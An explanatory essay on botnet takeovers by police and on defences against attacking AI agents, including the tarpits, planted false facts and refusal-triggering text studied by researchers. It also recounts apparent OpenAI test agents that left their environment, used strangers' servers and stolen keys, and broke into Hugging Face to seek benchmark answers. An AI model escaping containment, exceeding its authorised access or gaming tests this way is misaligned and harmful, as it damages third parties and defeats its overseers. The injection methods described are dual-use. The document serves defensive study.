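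The FBI's operation against Qakbot could not recover passwords that the criminals had already stolen, so the FBI and the Dutch police let people check online whether their passwords had been taken. The Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks infections, also sent data to 201 national response teams and to network owners, according to the Justice Department's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*. Home users who never checked online may not have learned that the FBI had run a program on their computers.

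Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* criticised the QakBot warrant as too broad. The FBI got into the botnet's central servers four days after the judge approved the warrant, so it probably did not know at the time of approval whose computers it would reach. The criticism is fair, but the method limited the risk because only computers running QakBot would request instructions. The warrant the Justice Department (2023) applied for also barred agents from copying content or altering how the machines worked, beyond what the affidavit described.

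PlugX was a spying tool, and the Justice Department says the Chinese government paid hackers to develop this version. The French company Sekoia discovered its control server in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. Sekoia had found that PlugX would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command and reported that it did not disturb a computer's legitimate functions or collect any content. Each warrant ran for a limited time, so the FBI obtained nine in succession, and the last expired on 3 January 2025.

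It is unclear how complete the PlugX clean-up was. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) cites an FBI count of at least 45,000 American internet addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of machines cleaned. These figures don't show what share of infected computers was missed, because a provider may give one home computer many addresses over a year. This version of PlugX also spreads on USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect a cleaned computer.

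### Operations in 2026

A botnet can also work without a central server. In Sality, which dates from 2003, infected computers passed commands directly to one another. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that on 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with American and European authorities, interfered with the list of infected machines that the network relied on, so that the network permanently cut them off. This was closer to diversion than to takeover, because CrowdStrike broke the operator's contact with the machines without removing the malware. Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find the infected computers and help their owners.

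Sality's operator had access to at most one million machines at the peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Kapko reports more than 11 million infected devices, but according to The Brussels Times, that is the number of internet addresses linked to Sality over the years.

Four months earlier the FBI had made more extensive changes to private equipment. Russian military intelligence had altered the settings of home and small-office routers to intercept passwords. The Justice Department says the FBI sent compromised routers in the United States commands that collected evidence of the intrusion, restored the proper settings and blocked the access the Russians had used. Owners could undo the changes with the reset button. The FBI changed thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge, according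 to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. The FBI also appears to have contacted the routers itself instead of answering their requests, so it had to identify the compromised ones correctly.

In November American authorities and their partners removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Gootloader gave ransomware gangs a way into victims' computers. Europol announced that 681 websites had been cleaned, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026). The two figures may be compatible, since one server can host many sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and Shadowserver was helping to identify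 infected systems and notify victims.

### Restraints, and two worms that had none

These operations were narrow in scope. A court approved the American part of each takeover, and the command usually made the malware do one thing it was already designed to do, such as stop running, update itself or delete itself. Agents also promised not to read what was on the machines. As a result, prosecutors in the Coreflood case could not count the infected computers, because they received nothing that would distinguish one from another.

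Notifying owners matters partly because it can reveal mistakes. The FBI reported no side effects from the PlugX command and says it tested the router commands extensively. But someone whose computer crashed would have no reason to suspect the FBI unless a notice arrived, and the FBI often relies on internet providers to pass notices on.

The FBI has come to rely less on owners' consent. In 2011 it uninstalled Coreflood only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing. By 2023 it was removing QakBot without asking, and in 2026 it changed the settings on people's routers and told them afterwards. Asking first is slow, and the FBI could not identify many of Coreflood's victims. But owners who are told only afterwards cannot warn the FBI that a machine is running something easily disrupted.

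Private individuals have tried to repair strangers' computers without any of these restraints. In August 2003 Blaster, a worm (malware that copies itself from one machine to the next), spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, which spread through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. The author set Welchia to delete itself in 2004.

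Welchia had much the same purpose as the police operations, but it had no control server through which infected machines would identify themselves. Instead, it searched for computers by sending out huge numbers of test messages. The traffic clogged networks, disrupting check-in at Air Canada and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and nobody could recall Welchia once it was spreading.

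BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, was more destructive. It searched for badly secured devices such as cameras and routers and damaged their software so that they stopped working. Its anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, a figure nobody has confirmed, and argued that criminals would otherwise add them to botnets. Even if that argument is right, the owners lost working equipment to prevent attacks aimed mostly at other people.

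### Which botnets came back

Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after police took its servers and less than seven months after the mass uninstall, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Police had arrested two people and seized the operators' backups. One participant in the takedown had predicted that it would be "very hard for them to recover", according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

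The operators came back with the help of another botnet, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet had previously installed TrickBot on its own victims, so some of those computers may have got TrickBot from Emotet. If so, the decision to leave other malware alone, which kept the police operation narrow, also gave the criminals a way to rebuild the botnet. The new botnet was much smaller at first. Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who track Emotet, said it did not "seem too large" and had not yet resumed sending spam.

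TrickBot had itself survived after security companies took down 94 per cent of its core servers in October 2020. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown, and found that TrickBot was the most prevalent malware family in May, June and September 2021.

The evidence on QakBot is mixed. The US Attorney in Los Angeles predicted that the seizures would keep it from coming back, but Lyons, reporting for The Register, writes that the botnet had returned three months later. In May 2025 prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, of Moscow, with leading the group. They allege that the group continued its attacks until at least January 2025 but used other methods "instead of a botnet", such as flooding employees with spam and then tricking them into granting access, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy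 Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*. Both accounts could be true if new copies of QakBot appeared but the network remained much smaller than before. The group seems to have lost its botnet in the takeover but continued to operate.

Governments that run such networks can also rebuild them. The Justice Department removed Russian military intelligence from hundreds of routers in January 2024, and two years later it had to do the same for another set.

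Police usually combine takeover with arrests or server seizures, so none of these cases shows the effect of takeover alone. Takeover can free machines that are already infected, which an arrest does not do. But it leaves the operators with their skills and contacts, and often their money, so it works best alongside arrests. In March 2026 American authorities seized servers behind four botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It is too early to know whether the operators or their customers will rebuild.

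CrowdStrike considers Sality beyond recovery, which may be true of the old network. But officials have not named the operator, who may still be able to build a new one.

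## How defenders turn an attacking AI agent against its task

Police can command a botnet because infected computers get their commands from a server. An attacking AI agent similarly depends on its target. It chooses each step based on the text the target returns, and the target's owner controls much of that text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers agents that attack systems to find their weaknesses, notes that a defender can therefore redirect an agent without modifying the attacker's model.

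The planted text may be a prompt injection or a false statement about the network. Some defences use it to waste the agent's time or lead the agent to worthless targets, and others use it to make the agent abandon the attack. A few use it for counter-intrusion, getting the agent to open its operator's computer to the defender.

### Holding an agent in a trap

Researchers began to publish such defences in late 2024. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) described Mantis, a system that runs fake services with obvious weaknesses alongside the real ones. Mantis sends its injected text only after a visitor breaks into one of these decoys. The delay spares visitors with no hostile purpose, and the researchers found that agents were easier to steer once their attack seemed to be succeeding.

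The defender chooses in advance what the text should achieve. One option is a "tarpit", an endless set of fake folders that the agent keeps exploring. The agent's model has to read every listing, so the operator's bill rises with each step. The other option is a counterstrike, in which the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the computer the agent runs on.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three open-source attack agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main tests and on two other models in a smaller set. The targets were three practice machines that a training site rates "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents broke into each machine in at least 60 per cent of runs. With it, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent of runs, and the defender achieved the chosen goal in about 95 per cent.

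The researchers were sensible to test Mantis on easy targets. They also tried two harder machines, but their best agent never broke into these even without Mantis, so those runs could not show whether the defence prevented anything. Their claim that agents stay in the tarpit indefinitely is less well supported, because each run ended after 30 rounds and the tests show only that most agents did not leave within that limit.

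An agent receives the defender's text only if it breaks into the decoy. In most cases where Mantis failed, the agent had tried to break in, failed, and moved on to the real service.

The models date from 2024, and the 95 per cent figure probably does not carry over to current ones. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. It shares its first author and one other with the Mantis study.

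### False facts instead of instructions

A defender can avoid that problem by giving the agent no instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents six strategies and 15 techniques for hiding valuable systems, exposing AI intruders and trapping them. Only one technique requires prompt injection. Most rely on false information, which an agent exploring an unfamiliar network can do little to check.

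Several techniques exploit the way agents search. The agents in these tests tended to follow one lead to its end before trying another. In 20 trials, an agent consistently followed a promising trail all the way through 250 nested folders. In another test, the researchers lured an agent into listing more than 2,000 files. The list stayed in the agent's working memory and made every later step about 60 times slower.

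The researchers first tested the techniques separately. They planted text in 4,233 items, such as files and web pages, and showed these to three attack tools running on four models. Average success rates ranged from 55 to 68 per cent across the models. False information counted as a success if it entered the agent's running notes, whether or not the attack then failed. Adding a prompt injection usually lowered the success rate, often because the model recognised the manipulation.

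The researchers then defended 11 practice machines with ten planted items each and attacked every machine three times with an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent never got in, so the paper reports that the defence protected all 11. But the agent had also failed to get into four of them without the defence, so the test demonstrates protection on seven machines, which is still a strong result against that agent.

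### Making a model refuse

A defender can also plant text that triggers a model's safety limits, so the model refuses to continue the attack. Tracebit, the company whose finding Schneier relayed, tested this on two Western models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek 4 Pro. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes 152 attack runs in a cloud account built to resemble a company's, with about 300 resources and ten deliberately included attack routes. Each agent started with limited access. In some runs, the account contained one decoy with a short text designed to cause a refusal.

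| Result of the attack | Runs without the decoy | Runs with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Full compromise: administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one of the ten routes completed | 91% | 15% |

Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93 per cent of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Kimi was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any route fell from 80 to 22 per cent.

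The comparison accounts contained no decoys, so the experiment does not strictly separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy holding it. The text is still the more likely cause. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's announcement of the study, reports that in the company's earlier tests, ordinary decoys warned defenders about eight minutes before the agent's first critical action, but the agent kept working.

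Tracebit also had to discard most of the texts it tried. A passage that stops a model in a short exchange often fails during a real attack, when the agent has already read a lot of other material. The figures are therefore for the best of many texts, which Tracebit chose through trials in a smaller simulated account.

Western and Chinese models refused different subjects, so a defender who does not know which model is attacking has to guess or plant several texts. Pasquini and colleagues have developed a way to identify the model from what it writes, using decoys that make an intruder supply written information before it gets what it is looking for. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. But it analyses the records afterwards, so it would need further work before defenders could use it to choose a text during an attack.

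Tracebit accessed the Chinese models through Chinese providers, so some refusals may have come from the providers' filters rather than the models. An attacker who downloads such a model and runs it privately avoids those filters, so the defender's text may work less well.

Malware authors had already used the same trick to stop AI tools from analysing their code, as Cox acknowledges. Tracebit believes it was the first to use it defensively, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had tested it nearly a year earlier. In one set of tests on GPT-4o, text designed to trigger a refusal worked about a third of the time by itself and 71 per cent of the time with a prompt injection added. Tracebit also found that adding one often helped. The earlier tests are independent evidence that the mechanism is real, but they used an older model and a different setting, so they do not confirm Tracebit's figures.

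Tracebit sells decoys and offers these texts as an option in its product. It has also called offensive AI agents "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", so it has a strong reason to show that decoys still work against them. But it published its method and texts, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

### Slowing an attack and raising its cost

In October, Tracebit published *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a larger study of traps that do not depend on refusals. It covers nine techniques, seven models and 773 runs, each with a two-hour limit. Unlike in the July study, the comparison runs also contained ordinary decoys, so the results show the effect of the added traps more clearly. Tracebit excluded refusals from the results instead of counting them as successes for the defence.

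Agents reached at least one objective, such as protected data, in 70 of 71 runs without the added traps, and in 13 of 70 with all nine techniques in place. Four of the seven models never reached an objective in their 40 runs against the full set. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight runs out of ten, although its average run time rose from 9 to 81 minutes. Tracebit says it has already found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects developers to train future models on material that includes its research.

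Some of the traps only delayed the attacker. One technique made the model GLM 5.3 take 31 minutes instead of 4 to reach its first objective, but the model still reached it in all ten runs. Such a delay helps only if someone responds to the alarm in time.

For the six models with complete records, the defence raised the attacker's average spending per objective 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10. But $31 is trivial for a criminal group that hopes to collect a ransom, and if the attacker is running the model on a stolen account, the account's owner pays.

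One planted document falsely described the real targets as decoys. By itself, it cut successful runs from 39 out of 40 to 2 out of 40 among the four models that never beat the full set of traps. Some agents believed the warning and left alone systems they could have broken into. Cox had written in July that warning an agent about deception made it less likely to do serious damage, but that defenders could not use this because attackers write the agent's instructions. A planted document lets defenders deliver the warning through the network instead.

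### Sending the attacker to a copy

All these defences leave the real system within the agent's reach, so they work only as long as the agent is fooled or refuses to continue. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used deception only to identify the attacker. Before any attack, an AI model analysed a web application's source code and planned fake pages and passwords. When a visitor used one of these, or sent a recognisable attack to a part of the site the plan had marked as risky, a router sent all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

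On 40 tasks built around known software flaws, Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the real applications without the defence and five with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, though only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. Because the researchers had used these 40 tasks to design the defence, they also tested ARTEX on 20 new ones, where its successes fell from 15 to none.

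In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked but hit the copy instead of the real system. This kind of defence can therefore protect a system from an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, even if the defender doesn't know about the flaw it exploits. In 30 of 120 defended tasks, ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret to its operator as genuine.

The comparison with AgentTrap, another 2026 defence, suggests why moving the attacker matters. AgentTrap places decoys beside a real weakness but leaves it reachable. It reduced successful attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent, according to Roh and colleagues. A third system, AgentSnare, also left the real weakness open, yet no successful attacks were reported on 15 tasks, so the difference may be partly due to how convincing the decoys were. Nobody has tested the three systems side by side.

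An attack can still succeed if it reaches the real application before the router has identified the visitor. Attackers were also easy to recognise in the experiments because each arrived through a separate channel, but on the open internet an attacker could change address and start again as a new visitor.

### Attackers who adapt

Schneier objects that a model without guardrails will not refuse. This objection applies directly to Tracebit's July method, and Tracebit has not tested models with their safety training removed. It does not apply to tarpits, false information or a router, because none of them relies on the model refusing.

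Removing an agent's guardrails could make it more vulnerable to other countermeasures. Pasquini and colleagues found that models were more likely to reject a command that looked openly malicious. In tests by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided running the defender's planted commands 44 per cent of the time, which they attribute to its general caution. A model that refuses nothing might run such commands more readily, but neither group tested one.

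Attackers can also filter what their agents read. *PromptArmor* (2025) showed that an ordinary language model, given suitable instructions, can find injected text and remove it before an agent sees it. This filter was built to protect legitimate agents, but an attacker could use it too. False information may be harder to filter, since a false statement about a network can look exactly like a true one.

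Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this trade-off by giving an attacking agent running on GPT-4o several kinds of protection.

| Attacker's precaution | Planted items that still worked | Harmless items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | Not applicable |
| Relevant excerpts from the researchers' own paper | 78% | 9% |
| Instructions to watch for these defences | 1% | 94% |
| Extra training on examples | 11% | 49% |
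| Several detectors deciding by majority | 14% | 25% |

An agent that rejects 94 per cent of harmless material can hardly attack anything. The majority vote looks more practical, but an agent that meets ten traps, each with an independent 14 per cent chance of working, has a 78 per cent chance of falling for at least one. The chance is lower if recognising one trap makes the agent better at recognising the rest.

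The researchers conclude that none of these precautions is practical, but their results for other models are less reassuring for defenders. When given excerpts from the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell for about 49 per cent of the planted items and rejected only 8 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama 3.1 fell for 52 per cent and rejected fewer than 2 per cent. The drawbacks of caution therefore depend heavily on the model, and a better model may be able to avoid many traps without becoming too suspicious to work.

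Attackers can also teach their agents to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified open-source decoys 97 per cent of the time when its instructions listed the signs of a decoy, and 19 per cent when they didn't. But if an agent avoids anything resembling a decoy, defenders can more easily scare it away from real systems, as Tracebit did with a false document.

Prompt injection remains unsolved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully fix it, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that it still works against current models, but the attackers in that study could revise their text after each failure. A defender usually plants a text once, without knowing which model will read it,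 and may get only one chance.

Pasquini and colleagues accept that attackers will learn to avoid known decoys and filter known phrases. They argue that the defence remains useful if it forces a person to supervise each attack, because attackers use agents to avoid paying for that labour. This is plausible for criminals who attack thousands of networks at once, but an intelligence service interested in one network can pay someone to supervise the attack.

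### What these defences add to ordinary repairs

The success rates come from practice machines and simulated accounts, and none of these studies reports stopping a real intruder. The nearest thing to field use is a decoy that the researchers Reworr and Volkov put on the open internet in 2024. It used injected text to make AI agents reveal themselves, but detecting agents is easier than stopping them. Tracebit said in July that it still hoped to explore with customers how well its texts work in practice.

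*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, tested whether decoys prevent anything that a repair would not. When a service leaked a real access key, the attacking agent stole the protected records in all 20 runs. It failed in all 20 runs after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the real one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than the repair, but it let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of the 20 runs that used it.

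In an earlier trial, an agent ignored every decoy because the real key was available, and it reached the records in six requests. Ghifiardi concludes that a decoy must be placed where the attacker has to look. The attacking models were very small, and the trial had only one run for each type of decoy, so neither experiment shows how a leading model would behave. But the comparison with a plain repair, which most of this research lacks, suggests that defenders should fix the weaknesses they know about and rely on deception for those they have not found, the situation Mantis and the router were designed for.

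### Harmless agents that read the same text

Decoys have traditionally given reliable alarms because legitimate users had no reason to touch them. AI agents weaken that assumption. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found a planted one, used it instead and lost its access. In another experiment, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the bait and left it alone. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the study.

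Text that triggers refusals could cause similar trouble. If a company's own maintenance agent reads it halfway through a job, the agent may stop. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company does not use. It also argues that an intruder is more likely to read everything it can find, while a maintenance agent usually looks up one particular item. Choosing texts by model helps with a company's own agents, but suppliers and customers may send in agents that run on any model.

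Mantis waits for proof of hostile intent before sending its text. This protects harmless agents better, because they receive the text only if they break into something. It doesn't protect security testers whom the company has hired to attack its systems, because Mantis would treat their agents as intruders. A tester caught in the tarpit loses some time and money, whereas a counterstrike would break into the tester's computer.

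### Stopping an agent or entering its operator's computer

Mantis's tarpit and its counterstrike both begin with text on the defender's own server. The tarpit wastes the operator's time and money while the defender stays out of the operator's computer. A successful counterstrike, however, gives the defender a working connection into that computer. Pasquini and colleagues write that the defender could use it to gather intelligence, seize the machine or move further into the attacker's network. This is counter-intrusion, even though the attacker's own agent ran the command that let the defender in.

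Several groups have shown that it is technically possible to turn an attacking AI agent against its task. Without using prompt injection, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got all three attack tools they tested to run untrusted code. Pasquini and colleagues report that a later system, BlackSea, uses booby-trapped files to run code on the attacker's machine and collect information about it. A defender can learn much more that way than by watching the agent's requests arrive.

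The counterstrike was also the more reliable of Mantis's two methods, because the agent had to obey only once. But the 2024 paper acknowledges the legal and ethical problems and notes that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sealed-off environment, where a defender who gets in will find little. Two years later, Pasquini and colleagues described such methods as "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back.

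The experiments also did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is striking back at an attacker without harming anyone else. The attacking agents ran on isolated virtual machines that the researchers had set up, so a successful counterstrike always reached the right computer and harmed nobody. A real attacker may run the agent on someone else's computer.

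## Why the machine that attacks may not belong to the attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They worked through a program that a stranger had put on a rented computer and left open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running the agents in a test and did not know where they had gone. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was involved. If Hugging Face had struck back at the machine the attack came from, it would have hit the stranger.

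A defender has to find out which machine is acting, who directs it and who is responsible for what it does. Lin separates the same questions in the story of Karen's hijacked computer in Arkansas, but a man in Greece was directing that computer from a keyboard. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a company can be responsible for an attack that none of its staff ordered or even noticed.

As in Karen's case, identifying the attacking machine is enough to block its traffic but not to punish anyone. A defender who wants to enter the machine also has to know who owns it.

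### What Hugging Face knew, and when

The agents had left the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and reached the internet. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), lists about 17,600 recovered actions between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday 13 July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes the company's later correction that the campaign lasted about four and a half days but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half of them.

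| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents enter its live systems on the 11th; staff cut them off on the 13th | Does not detect the intrusion |
| 16–17 | Announces the intrusion, with the operator and model unknown | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affects its data |
| 19 | Still does not know the operator | Investigates an alert about agents in one of its tests |
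| 20–21 | Learns on the 20th that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Makes the connection on the 20th and announces it on the 21st |

The autonomous agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, including one that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure what they were capable of. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure said that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish, and wrongly suggested that the system used either a commercial model whose safety limits someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without limits. By then, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

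Hugging Face was closer to the truth about the method. It said that the agents appeared to be using software built for security research, which was what OpenAI was doing. But criminals use such software too, so describing the tools accurately did not identify the operator. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face believed for five days that it was under criminal attack, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated. Delangue was right, but several developers have models capable of such an attack, and an attack by a customer misusing one might have looked much the same.

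With hindsight, the best clue was what the agents took. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to two sets of hacking tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, and its agents were looking for the answers. An ordinary thief would have little use for those answers, but a rival developer might want them to cheat on the same tests, so even this clue suggested only a type of culprit, not a particular company.

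Other evidence was confusing, although nobody had planted it to mislead. The agents left code from hacking tests throughout Hugging Face's systems, and staff struggled to tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. When in doubt, they rebuilt the system. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

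Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety limits blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own computers. Refusals hindered the victim in this case. The attacking agents ran with reduced refusals, so planted texts like Tracebit's might well have failed against them.

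### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face could not have identified the operator with certainty from its own records, which had to be compared with OpenAI's. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found access keys for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account at another online service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys, it replied that it had already cancelled two while dealing with the intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

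Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its investigation, along with the name of an OpenAI server. The name alone would have been ambiguous, because an attacker's records can contain the names of its victims as well as its own machines. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal research systems, so an investigator who saw only the server's name could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another target.

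OpenAI's own ignorance is harder to excuse. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool warned that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. They knew which machines were misbehaving and who owned them, but misjudged what the agents might do next. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion in July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI's report dates this enquiry to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates it to 16 July.

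By then the agents had been loose for about a week. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, counts roughly ten days from the agents' escape until OpenAI realised they were its own. It recommends that companies rehearse an incident in which they do not yet know that the attack is coming from their own systems. This is sensible because the operator of a stray agent can usually stop it more safely than a victim can.

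### The stranger's computer

The agents launched their attack from infrastructure belonging to Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had published an application that compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. The agents took control of the customer's section of the system, ran commands from it and sent their traffic through it. According to Modal and OpenAI's report, the agents did not breach Modal's platform or affect any other customer's work.

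Hugging Face was still correcting its account of who owned what more than two weeks after the attack ended, even though OpenAI had come forward by then. Forlini reports that the company amended its timeline on 29 July to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal. According to Dubach, it made another correction on 30 July, explaining that an unknown third party had deployed the application named CyberGym and that the people who maintain ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's test. A defender who had trusted the application's name during the attack could have blamed the wrong people within minutes.

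The agents used other people's accounts as well as the launchpad. OpenAI (2026) found four, each at a different outside service. The agents relayed traffic through one and stored data in another, but only read from the remaining two. They also used access keys that Hugging Face's own users had accidentally exposed online, so some of the hostile activity came from accounts belonging to the company's customers. Hugging Face could reasonably have closed those accounts as a precaution, but it would have been wrong to treat their owners as attackers.

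Suppose Hugging Face had used a counterstrike like the one in Mantis. If the agent had run the planted command on the launchpad, Hugging Face would have entered the application of a Modal customer who had been careless but had attacked nobody. If the agent had run it inside OpenAI's test environment, and the connection had worked, Hugging Face would have entered OpenAI's research network. OpenAI was responsible for the agents, but it was also under attack from them. In both cases, Hugging Face would have believed it was entering a criminal's computer.

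Hugging Face defended itself by closing the flaws through which the agents had entered, cancelling the stolen keys and rebuilding the machines the agents had reached. These measures did not require knowing who operated the agents, and would have worked equally well against a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a test that had gone wrong.

The summary of Hugging Face's timeline says, however, that the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". Hugging Face used these logs to reconstruct the attack. Neither the summary nor Modal's statement explains how Hugging Face obtained them, or whether Modal or its customer agreed.

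The missing detail matters because a defender who gets a computer's logs from its owner is simply cooperating with another victim. Entering the computer and copying the logs without permission is counter-intrusion, even if the defender damages nothing. "Counter-intervention" could describe either, so the episode is not evidence that hacking back succeeded or that Hugging Face did anything improper. But some of the best evidence about the attack was on a computer that belonged to neither the defender nor the attacker, which shows why defenders are tempted to break into such computers.

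### If the company had been Chinese

Schneier asks readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese model from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he writes. He also asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI, a question lawyers have not been able to answer confidently. His point is about unequal treatment, but the example also shows how quickly people can blame a government for a machine's attack without evidence for each step connecting the two.

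Investigators might first establish that the agents ran on a Chinese model. Pasquini and colleagues' method for identifying a model from its writing could help with that, but it cannot identify who is running the model. Several of the best Chinese models are free to download, so the operator could be anyone with enough computing power. Hugging Face, for example, investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An outsider who learned only that a Chinese model had processed thousands of attack commands on Hugging Face's computers might have suspected Z.ai, even though Hugging Face was using the model for its own investigation.

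Even if investigators traced the agents to a Chinese company's own computers, they would still have to decide whether the company had ordered the attack. OpenAI, for example, did not order the attack on Hugging Face. People at OpenAI chose the test, the tools and the computing power, as Dubach points out, but the agents chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI is answerable for running such a test without adequate containment, which is a different charge from espionage. Attributing an attack to the Chinese state would require separate evidence, such as an order or a payment.

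Schneier is probably right about the crisis anyway, because governments might react before anyone had gathered that evidence. In the real case, OpenAI called a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off. The two companies then settled the matter quickly because OpenAI volunteered what it knew and was already a Hugging Face customer, so they could compare access keys. A Chinese company might have kept quiet for fear of sanctions, or because its government told it to. If it had confessed to an accident, officials in Washington might not have believed it.

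SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's admission as marketing until someone independent corroborated it, since a story about a model too clever to contain also advertises the model. Hugging Face's evidence soon supported the main facts.

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine its agents' behaviour. One group, the research institute METR, found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). A foreign company that wanted others to believe an attack was an accident would probably have to open its records similarly, and few would find that easy during a diplomatic crisis.

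### Spies inside other spies' networks

The agents at Hugging Face used a stranger's computer because it was convenient. Intelligence services have also worked through other people's systems, sometimes those of rival spies, which can cast suspicion on the wrong country.

Turla is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the FSB, Russia's security service. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency announced that Turla had broken into the systems of Iranian hackers. It had used their control servers to send its own commands to computers the Iranians had already infected, much as police do when they take over a botnet. It had also acquired some of the Iranians' tools and searched at least 35 countries for machines on which they had left a backdoor.

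A victim who examined one of these computers would have found Iranian software that reported to an Iranian server, and might have wrongly concluded that Iran was behind the latest theft.

The opposite mistake was also possible. In 2017 and early 2018 the British agency published warnings about two tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that it had seen Turla using. It later concluded that the tools were very probably Iranian in origin. Anyone who had relied on the warnings to recognise Turla could have mistaken an Iranian intrusion for a Russian one.

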